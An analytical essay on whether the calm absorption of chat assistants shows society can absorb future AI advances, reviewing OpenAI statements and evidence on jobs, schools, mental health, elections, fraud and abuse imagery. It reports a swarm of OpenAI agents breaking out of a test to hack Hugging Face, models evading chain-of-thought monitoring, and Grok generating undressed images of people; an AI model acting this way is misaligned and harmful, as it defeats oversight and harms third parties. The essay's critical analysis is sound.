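# Does the smooth absorption of past AI advances show that society can absorb the next ones?

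## The argument from past absorption and who makes it

The argument from past absorption is that society will cope with future advances in artificial intelligence (AI) because it coped with earlier ones. People make it in company essays, interviews and ordinary conversation, usually in a sentence or two, and their example is the chat assistant. OpenAI, an American AI company, launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By June 2025 hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day, according to *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most people's daily lives changed little over the same period, so it's natural to expect that society will absorb the next advances too.

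Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier advances in AI caused alarm when they appeared.
2. Daily life went on after each of them.
3. Future advances will resemble the earlier ones.
4. So society will cope with future advances.

People often leave out the premise about alarm, but it matters. If nobody had worried about chat assistants, their quiet arrival would show only that a harmless product did no harm. Because people did worry, and apparently for nothing, the listener learns to discount the next warning as well. (A favourite exhibit is the dispute of 2019 over GPT-2, an early text generator that OpenAI at first released only in part.)

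The premise that daily life went on after past AI advances does not by itself establish that society will cope with the next ones. The premise describes absorption, in which a society takes a new technology into ordinary use while its essential functions continue. The conclusion is about adaptability, also called resilience, which is the capacity to notice, assess and repair the problems a change brings. A society can absorb a technology without showing much adaptability if the technology caused few problems that needed repair. A good record of absorption is therefore evidence of adaptability only to the extent that such problems arose and people repaired them.

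The argument depends mostly on a premise that its proponents seldom state, which is that the next advances will resemble past ones. Two kinds of advance would put this in doubt. A capability jump is an increase in what AI systems can do that is large compared with earlier steps. A rapid takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, usually because AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Someone who expects neither has good reason to treat the next advance like the last, but anyone who expects either needs a further reason to think the past record still applies.

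### The strong form and the conditional form

The argument has two forms, and people who make it shift between them. The strong form is that people adapt to almost anything, however fast it comes. The conditional form is that people adapt when change is gradual enough for them to see what is happening and respond.

Evidence for the conditional form does not establish the strong one. Suppose that every AI advance so far arrived gradually and that society coped each time. Both forms predict exactly this record. If we treat them as rules without exceptions, then P(record | strong form) = P(record | conditional form) = 1. By Bayes' rule, the record then leaves the odds between the two unchanged, and so would any further gradual successes. Only a case of abrupt change could distinguish them.

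A defender of the strong form can reply that some past changes were abrupt. ChatGPT's rapid adoption gives this reply some force, but how fast a product spreads is different from how fast its capabilities grow. The defender can also reply that future progress will be gradual too. That may be true, but the defender has then moved to the conditional form and added a forecast about the pace of AI research, which needs evidence other than past calm.

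### Iterative deployment: the conditional form as company policy

OpenAI adopted the conditional form of the argument early. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described how the company meant to bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI would build successively more powerful systems, release them, and gain experience from running them in the real world. This is called iterative deployment, in which developers release AI systems in steps so that they and society can learn from each one.

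The company's central claim was that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. It also argued that, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, planning without seeing how people used the technology would go badly. A series of weaker releases, it said, would mean fewer occasions when humanity had only one chance to get things right.

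A company releases a system, and users find faults and unforeseen uses. The company responds within weeks or months, legislators and employers respond more slowly, and then the next system comes out. This cycle protects people as long as each round's mistakes are small enough to survive and the fixes arrive before the next system makes them obsolete, but frequent releases don't ensure either condition.

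OpenAI seems to have understood this, because it attached conditions to the policy. It said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, for instance because releases were empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. It thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that slowing down might be important to give society enough time to adapt, even if the technical problems did not require it. It also said that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and it expected the final stages to go fast even if the transition started slowly.

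That last expectation is hard to reconcile with the premise that the next advances will resemble past ones. In 2023 OpenAI, which would later cite the calm of the early years, was already forecasting that the late years would be different. *Planning for AGI and beyond* also offers reasoning rather than a finding, since OpenAI named no past transition in which gradualness had made the difference. The reasoning is still plausible, but it does not support the conclusion that society can handle a sudden change.

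### The smooth curve

Altman gave the clearest statement of the strong form two years later. In June 2025, he wrote that technological progress would keep accelerating and that people would remain "capable of adapting to almost anything". On this view, human adaptation keeps pace even as change speeds up.

One of several supports he offered was the change in jobs after the Industrial Revolution, which he took as a guide to how quickly people assimilate new tools. Another was that wonders become routine, "and then table stakes". After an initial shock, he observed, most people had become used to living with remarkable digital intelligence, and they moved quickly from amazement at a well-written paragraph to asking when the machine would write a novel.

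This is hard to dispute as an observation about feelings. But people can get used to a technology without fixing what is wrong with it, and Altman's own essay includes an example. He describes social media feeds as misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its users want over the long term, because the algorithms exploit people's short-term preferences to keep them scrolling. Billions of people are used to these feeds, but by his account the problem remains.

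His most interesting supporting argument is that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He asked readers to imagine how a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what the five years were actually like.

The geometry is right, because if capability grows as C(t) = e^(kt), the ratio C(t + s)/C(t) equals e^(ks) whatever the starting date t. From every point on the curve, the past looks flat and the future looks steep relative to the present level. An observer therefore can't use the flat past to predict what lies ahead, since it would look the same a year before a catastrophe as it would if no catastrophe were coming.

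Whether the curve suggests that society can cope with the next advances depends on which feature of it causes the strain. If a quantity doubles at each step, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the steps are all alike in proportional terms, and a society that handled one doubling has handled something very similar to the next. In absolute terms, though, the step from 8 to 16 adds 8, which is more than the 7 added by all the earlier steps together. If the strain on institutions follows proportional change, the premise that the next steps will resemble past ones holds up well. If it follows absolute change, or if particular dangers begin at particular levels (the ability to break into most computer systems, say), each step is larger than all the past progress that people cite as reassurance. Altman's essay does not settle which of these is right, and a smooth curve is compatible with all of them.

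The exercise about 2020 is also weak because it relies on readers' memory of what they once expected. That memory can be distorted by hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it seemed beforehand. A reader who knows that 2025 turned out to be manageable will find it hard to remember how uncertain that once seemed.

Altman did expect whole classes of jobs to disappear and some things to go "really wrong", and he warned that a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of users could do great harm. The path he sketched begins with solving the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. The next step is to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) cheap and widespread, and he called society resilient, creative and quick to adapt when describing this step. Given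 that order, his confidence in resilience assumes that the hardest technical problem has already been solved. The sentence about adapting to almost anything does not include that condition.

### The Turing test and the second scenario

Five months after Altman's essay, OpenAI made the same observation about the Turing test. In the popular version of the test, a machine passes if it converses so well that people take it for a human. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) opens by remarking that this milestone went "whooshing by" while daily life kept going. People had discussed it for decades, and when it came they got some good new products, but not much about the world changed. OpenAI also forecast that day-to-day life would still feel "surprisingly constant" through several years of rapid progress, because the way people live has a lot of inertia.

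This is the argument in nearly complete form: a dreaded or longed-for threshold, a quiet aftermath and a forecast of more quiet. Directly after the passage on the Turing test, however, OpenAI gave a reason to doubt that the quiet tells us much. Most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, it wrote, and the gap between how people were using AI and what AI could already do was "immense". If that is right, daily life stayed constant partly because exposure was low, exposure being how far a technology has entered work and institutions and how much it can do there. People had adapted to the part of the technology they used. (Altman also invoked the economy's inertia in a podcast that Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* covered in August 2026.)

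OpenAI then described two schools of thought. The first holds that AI is a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, and that its effects will unfold in ways that give society a chance to adapt with the usual tools of public policy. The second holds that superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has not seen before. OpenAI concluded that if society would find it difficult to adapt to this in the "normal way", people should not expect typical regulation to do much either. Governments and developers would have to coordinate closely across several countries, especially on bioterrorism and on AI that improves itself.

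The company put no probability on either its forecast that daily life will stay constant or its scenario in which adaptation fails. It used them for different parts of its policy advice. OpenAI wanted systems at about the level of late 2025 to "diffuse everywhere" with minimal additional regulation, and past absorption supports that fairly well, because those systems closely resembled ones people already used. Its advice on superintelligence did not rely on the past record.

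It also recommended building an "AI resilience ecosystem" in either case, modeled on cybersecurity. People reduced the internet's risks to a tolerable level by building encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams over time, rather than by adopting a single policy. Altman had described resilience in June as a trait that society has, but by November OpenAI was describing it as something that somebody would have to build. Society's past calm can't show that protections work if they haven't been built yet.

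In April 2026, Altman again compared AI with older technologies, this time in a statement of company principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wrote that AI would give people more capability and agency, as earlier technologies had, and that what people could do with it would "dwarf" what they did with steam engines or electricity. On this view, AI resembles earlier technologies in kind but not in the size of its effects, whereas the steam engine is a reassuring precedent only if AI resembles it in both respects.

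### How the positions moved in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Altman was still discussing the incident in early September, in an interview with Axios (2026) at a G20 summit. He said that "it has all gone quite well so far", better than people had expected, and that "we have risen to this challenge all along the way." This is the argument from past absorption in its everyday form. Altman added that the challenge grows as models improve, but so do the tools for meeting it.

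In the same conversation he spoke of "sailing in unknown waters" and predicted that progress on alignment and safety would set the pace of his company's work from then on. He also declined to treat the Hugging Face breach as a single incident onto which people could project all sorts of things. He thought caution was warranted because progress was fast and models were becoming superhuman in many respects. Refusing to generalise from one failure is sensible, and the same restraint ought to apply to generalising from a handful of successes.

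A few days later, OpenAI's chief scientist contradicted the premise that the next advances will resemble past ones. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that if development continued on its path, the systems of the next few years would probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and would increasingly drive their own development. He was concerned that no one was prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence kept rising rapidly.

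Besides the size of the jumps, Pachocki cited OpenAI's shrinking ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, its main means of checking its models. In this method, researchers read the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. Weaker monitoring may matter more for adaptability than raw capability does, because people have to notice a problem before they can assess and repair it. Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards.

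Outsiders should weigh this testimony carefully. Pachocki's expectation about the pace of progress comes from internal results that others can't inspect, and a laboratory has commercial reasons to describe its future products as momentous. But he was also admitting that his company's main safety tool was getting weaker, which he is unlikely to have invented for advertising.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dropped some of Pachocki's hedges when he restated the essay point by point in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. In his version, Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing their own successors) in a few years, and no one is prepared. Pachocki's own forecast was alarming but less certain. He wrote that the present speed of progress *could* be sustained into recursive self-improvement, and that he was *concerned* no one was prepared.

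In October Altman acknowledged that learning by experience would involve some harm. Brendan Bordelon of Politico had asked him how OpenAI differed from its rival Anthropic. Part of his answer, as Common Dreams quoted it from the interview, was that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He added that his preference for lighter regulation came with accepting that some bad things would happen "as society figures out the resilience".

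This is the conditional form of the argument, with the harm acknowledged. Iterative deployment always implied that people would discover some problems by suffering them, and Altman deserves some credit for saying so. But he treats resilience as something society has yet to work out, and he assumes that the bad things will be small enough for society to recover from. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet hostile to the industry, collected replies that were mostly abuse. The pollster Adam Carlson came closest to the real difficulty when he objected to talk of accepting bad things without "specifying exactly what you mean". The specifics matter because society would be far better placed to learn from a wave of fraud than from an engineered epidemic.

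Altman made his sharpest remark at the New York Times DealBook Summit. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, he said it "would be very bad" if AI companies and the rest of the world handled the next four years as they had handled the last four. The interviewer had asked him about the safety practices of Anthropic, whose shares were due to begin trading the next day, and Altman was complaining about a race in which no company knows what the others are doing. He was talking about conduct and did not say that the last four years had gone badly. He also rejected the view that increasingly powerful AI cannot be aligned with human goals.

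At the same event, Business Today reported, Altman said that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, strongly disagreed with the idea of a gradual handover of control to AI. He may not have intended it, but this objection bears on the conditional form of the argument. If a slow transfer of control would be bad, gradual change does not guarantee a good outcome. People might adjust to every step and still end up with a result they would never have chosen.

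### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT launched, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. It also proposes that developers pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. In a post on X reproduced in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me".

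OpenAI favoured locating the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N words (more exactly, word fragments) that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Both tests measure AI systems and their developers' control over them, not whether hospitals, courts or power companies could deal with the next system, which is what the argument from past absorption is about.

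The 2026 statements retract less of the 2025 essays than the headlines suggest. OpenAI gave up the idea that developers can carry on as before and expect to keep control. It also gave up open-ended progress, since it now wants a limit on AI's lead over people, though one that can be moved. Its chief scientist no longer expected the coming advances to be of a size anyone was prepared to deal with.

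After the Hugging Face breach, Altman repeated the claim that things have gone well so far. He did not retract the sentence about adapting to almost anything, and neither the November proposal nor Pachocki's essay mentions it. The proposal calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Pachocki, though alarmed, kept the company's research directed at recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He thought the need for defences against other AI systems was the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. OpenAI has therefore kept the premise about daily life in its public statements but dropped the premise that the next advances will resemble past ones.

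Much of this was already in the 2023 plan, which provided for slowing down so that society could adapt and for changing course if the dangers grew. The strong form of the argument, from June 2025, therefore looks like a departure from the company's stated view, and its position in autumn 2026 looks like a return to that view under pressure. It is unclear what the return amounts to in practice. OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Yet The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that the leading companies, including OpenAI, had kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slower pace. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the November proposal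 does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen to one that did not.

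## Deciding what counts as absorbed: the record of chat assistants

People who say that society absorbed chat assistants without a crisis seldom say whose crisis would count, how severe it would have to be, or how to measure it. Until they do, no evidence could show the claim to be false. Absorption is also a weak standard, since a technology could ruin thousands of people without stopping any of society's essential functions.

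A rough scale makes the claim testable. It is a working tool for this comparison, not an established measure:

1. People adjust with little loss.
2. People adjust, but some groups suffer serious loss, such as death, sexual exploitation, or the loss of a livelihood or savings.
3. Authorities need emergency measures, such as a ban at a few days' notice.
4. An essential function fails. Hospitals can't treat patients, say, or officials can't hold a valid election.

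Each domain's rating is based on the group that fared worst, not the average person, and counts only harm to which AI plausibly contributed. Every level below 4 counts as absorption, so someone who says there was "no crisis" may mean only that nothing essential failed but be understood to mean that little was lost.

It also helps to set the levels before looking at the evidence, since otherwise people can change them to fit the outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises planners to make the triggers for rethinking a plan concrete and tie them to things observers can measure.

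### Work: the Danish evidence

Some of the best evidence of a mild effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots ought to affect early, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 people to each of two rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

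Their method compares how chatbot users' earnings changed with how non-users' earnings changed:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Once Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted that earlier gap, the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Nearly 98% of users also said that chatbots had not changed their earnings. An earlier version of the paper (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) put the limit at 1% and reported average time savings of only 3%.

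These results are strong evidence about people who already had jobs. Everyone in the survey worked in one of the 11 occupations when the researchers drew the sample, so the earnings comparison could not show losses to people no firm had hired. It would also miss anything that affected users and non-users equally, such as an industry-wide hiring freeze by firms that expected AI to do the work later.

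Humlum and Vestergaard partly addressed this problem by comparing workplaces. Early-career employment had fallen in several of the Danish occupations too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. About 43% of workplaces did so, and their early-career share could have fallen by at most about a third of a percentage point, given the data. Adoption could therefore explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points of an overall fall of about 0.6 points. More than three quarters of the decline had other causes, which could still include a hiring freeze in anticipation of AI.

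### Work: young Americans in exposed jobs

Newer American evidence is less comforting. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

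The figures for this age group show how a steady total can conceal a large loss. In November 2022 the more exposed occupations, which are the top two fifths of the ranking by exposure, held about 57% of the young workers. By June 2026 employment there had fallen by about 11%, while in the other occupations it had grown by about 10%. The total change is the average of the two, weighted by size:

0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × (+10%) ≈ −2%

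The 19% comes from the same two numbers, because 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81. Total employment for people in their early twenties fell by only 2%. Workers of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss barely affects the figure for all ages, which rose by about 6%.

The losses are also hard to see because they came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, which firms don't announce. Young workers already in those jobs did not quit or lose them more often than before. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly complements the worker.

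Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. When they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the relative decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 9, and the remainder was only marginally significant. It is unclear whether that control removes a rival explanation or part of AI's own effect, since chatbots are best at the written knowledge that colleges teach. The gap had also moved before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, and about 13 points of the roughly 30-point fall since mid-2020 reversed that boom.

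The 19% loss is also better read as an estimate for the ADP clients in this panel than as a national figure. These clients are larger than typical American firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey. The survey estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with no gap.

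### Work: the rival explanation and the graduates of 2026

Remote work spread shortly before chatbots did, and it reached mostly the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argued in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers had confused the effects of the two. They assembled data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. An occupation's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

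When Lambert and Schindler tested remote work and AI separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often undetectable. They argue that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms prefer people with experience.

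The timing helps their case. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming pointed out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), also linked graduate unemployment to remote work rather than AI.

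But an early start can't explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's control for remote work to the payroll data, the decline in the most exposed occupations shrank only from about 18 points to about 15. They also replicated the rival specification as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires. They attribute the disagreement to Lambert and Schindler's data, which came from online professional profiles and job advertisements. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI, and their results cover only the relative hiring of juniors up to 2025.

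In the most recent test, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment among 2026 graduates in June, July and August, because 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces used enough AI for an effect to show. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two points higher when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, but this measure showed no significant increase either. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, a Greek report drawing on the Washington Post, gave their summer rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 as 7.3%, higher than a year earlier but within the normal range.

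Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with a real loss in exposed occupations. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't show the switch. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds another reason for calm by reporting that unemployment also rose among young workers without degrees, who are much less exposed to AI. Still, a general slump can hurt both groups while AI makes things worse for graduates.

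On this evidence, work belongs at level 1 for most employees and provisionally at level 2 for people trying to enter exposed occupations. If remote work explains the whole gap, level 1 would apply to everyone. If AI explains even half of it, thousands of people have lost a first step in their careers, and nobody yet knows how much of that loss they will make up later. The payroll sample also leaves out freelancers, including many translators and illustrators. Brookings researchers found no disruption across the economy but said the effect on narrow groups such as writers and translators remained uncertain.

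### Education

Schools and universities have kept teaching and awarding qualifications, so education is at level 1 for now, though it is less certain than it was what the qualifications certify. Figures on cheating are a poor guide because they count only proven cases, and detection is weak. Records the Guardian collected from British universities in 2025 showed nearly 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written answers under the names of 33 invented students at the University of Reading, and markers failed to flag 94% of the answers.

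AI may also have replaced older ways of cheating instead of adding to them. In *Cheating in the age of generative AI*, Lee and colleagues (2024) surveyed American high-school students before and after ChatGPT's release and found that roughly the same share admitted to some form of cheating.

Learning matters more than cheating, and in experiments the effect of AI on learning has depended on how the tool works. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with mathematics practice among Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025)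 found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in class.

The Turkish result is the best reason to fear that education will move to level 2, because most students use ordinary chatbots. But a lower score on one exam doesn't show a lasting deficit, which would take years of comparable tests to establish. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had already created new work for 10% of teachers who had never used one, mostly in watching for and responding to students' use.

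### Mental health

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that, in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

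These numbers measure distress that people expressed in conversations with ChatGPT. They don't show that ChatGPT caused it. About one in twenty American adults reports serious suicidal thoughts in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in crisis. Talking to ChatGPT may have helped some of them. OpenAI warned that such cases are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly.

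The lawsuits concern whether chatbots harmed the people who used them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more suits against the company followed in November, several of them over suicides. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle a case over the death of a 14-year-old. The settlement leaves undecided whether a chatbot caused the death.

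These young people had talked with chatbots at length before they died. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The claim that the deaths would not have happened otherwise is still an allegation. But OpenAI's admission is enough to put mental health provisionally at level 2, because the protection was weakest for the people who talked longest.

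National statistics are unlikely to show whether chatbots have changed the number of suicides. The United States records about 49,000 suicides a year, so 200 additional deaths caused by chatbots would raise the total by 0.4%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Any deaths that chatbots prevented would be similarly hard to detect. A better test would follow similar people with and without heavy chatbot use, but researchers would need records that the companies hold.

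### Elections

Elections are the clearest case of a mild outcome, at level 1. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) to mislead voters on a large scale. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases from around the world and judged that half involved no intent to deceive. People who did mean to deceive could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during that year's British, French and European elections, and no clear evidence that they changed a result.

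The reassurance applies better to deepfakes than to chat assistants, which are distinctive in being able to argue with one person at length. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had participants discuss a candidate with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements usually do. The shifts were around ten points in Canada and Poland. However, the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign would first have to find voters willing to do so.

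Nobody outside the companies can see how often people ask assistants about candidates, or whether the answers lean one way. Studies of viral content count material that spreads publicly, such as deepfakes, so they would miss the effect of these private conversations even if it were large.

### Fraud

Fraud is the hardest domain to rate because the official totals are large but don't separate out the frauds that involved AI. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than in 2023, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The FBI's internet crime centre counted $16.6 billion in reported losses for the same year, up by a third. Many victims could not tell whether a person or a machine wrote the message that fooled them, and many never report the fraud.

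Individual cases show that AI can contribute to serious losses. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. But criminals ran similar schemes by email long before, and reported losses were already rising steeply before ChatGPT. In 2024 losses grew again, but the number of reports to the Federal Trade Commission hardly changed. If cheap automated messages had simply multiplied the successful attempts, the number of reports would probably have risen too. These counts support only a range, from level 1 to level 2.

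### Abuse imagery

Sexual images made with AI are the best evidence against the claim that chat assistants arrived without an emergency. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Some of the increase may be due to more searching and better recognition, and many offenders use image generators that run on their own computers, not chat assistants. But the harm to a child whose face appears in such a video is serious, so the domain is at least at level 2.

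Larger counts exist, but they can make the problem look worse than it is. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports from American technology companies, logged 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025 alone. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images while scanning material it had collected to train AI models. Those reports are some evidence of what is on the internet, but almost no evidence of how many new images people made with AI.

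Then, around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X began asking its built-in assistant, Grok, to undress people, including children, in photographs. Grok often complied, and the pictures appeared in public. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service within days, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the feature. The blocks fit level 3 because the harm was already happening and the company had not stopped it. A ban alone would not justify that rating, since governments sometimes ban things unnecessarily, as critics said Italy did when it blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over privacy. The blocks on Grok were local and brief, and most people elsewhere noticed no change in their daily lives.

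## Checking memory against records made at the time

Most people rely on memory rather than records for what happened when ChatGPT arrived. Memory can make a transition seem smoother than it was, because the outcome comes to seem inevitable, people forget how uncertain they were beforehand, and the unpleasant parts fade. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, because one can occur without the others. Someone might accurately remember being worried in 2023, for example, and still wrongly believe there was never any reason to worry.

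### How an outcome comes to seem inevitable

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on hindsight bias in Israel in the 1970s. For a 1975 paper, reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), he had about 370 students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had really happened, so three of these groups were told something false.

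Learning an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57%.

The students also reinterpreted the evidence. Those who believed the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought this less important. People looking back on a calm transition may similarly treat whatever favoured calm as decisive and dismiss the warning signs as unimportant.

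Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. He asked another 94 to guess what uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This last result is the most relevant to how people judge past alarm about AI, because if we overestimate how well others could have foreseen the calm, those who worried will look more foolish than they were.

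Some of the increase could be legitimate learning, as Fischhoff acknowledged. A person who has seen several similar wars and then hears of another Gurkha victory should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances. But that doesn't justify the students' errors in the second and third experiments, where they had to reconstruct an uninformed opinion.

Replications have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one further failure in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Both failed replications also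 examined depressive symptoms, so they may be related projects.

The wider literature is more consistent. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), reported a correlation of r = 0.17 and called it small. The two results are close to each other once they are on the same scale:

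d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35

If estimates are normally distributed, d = 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate of its likelihood than about 65% of people who don't. This moderate distortion could make a worrying period seem somewhat safer than it was, but it's unlikely to make a catastrophe seem trivial.

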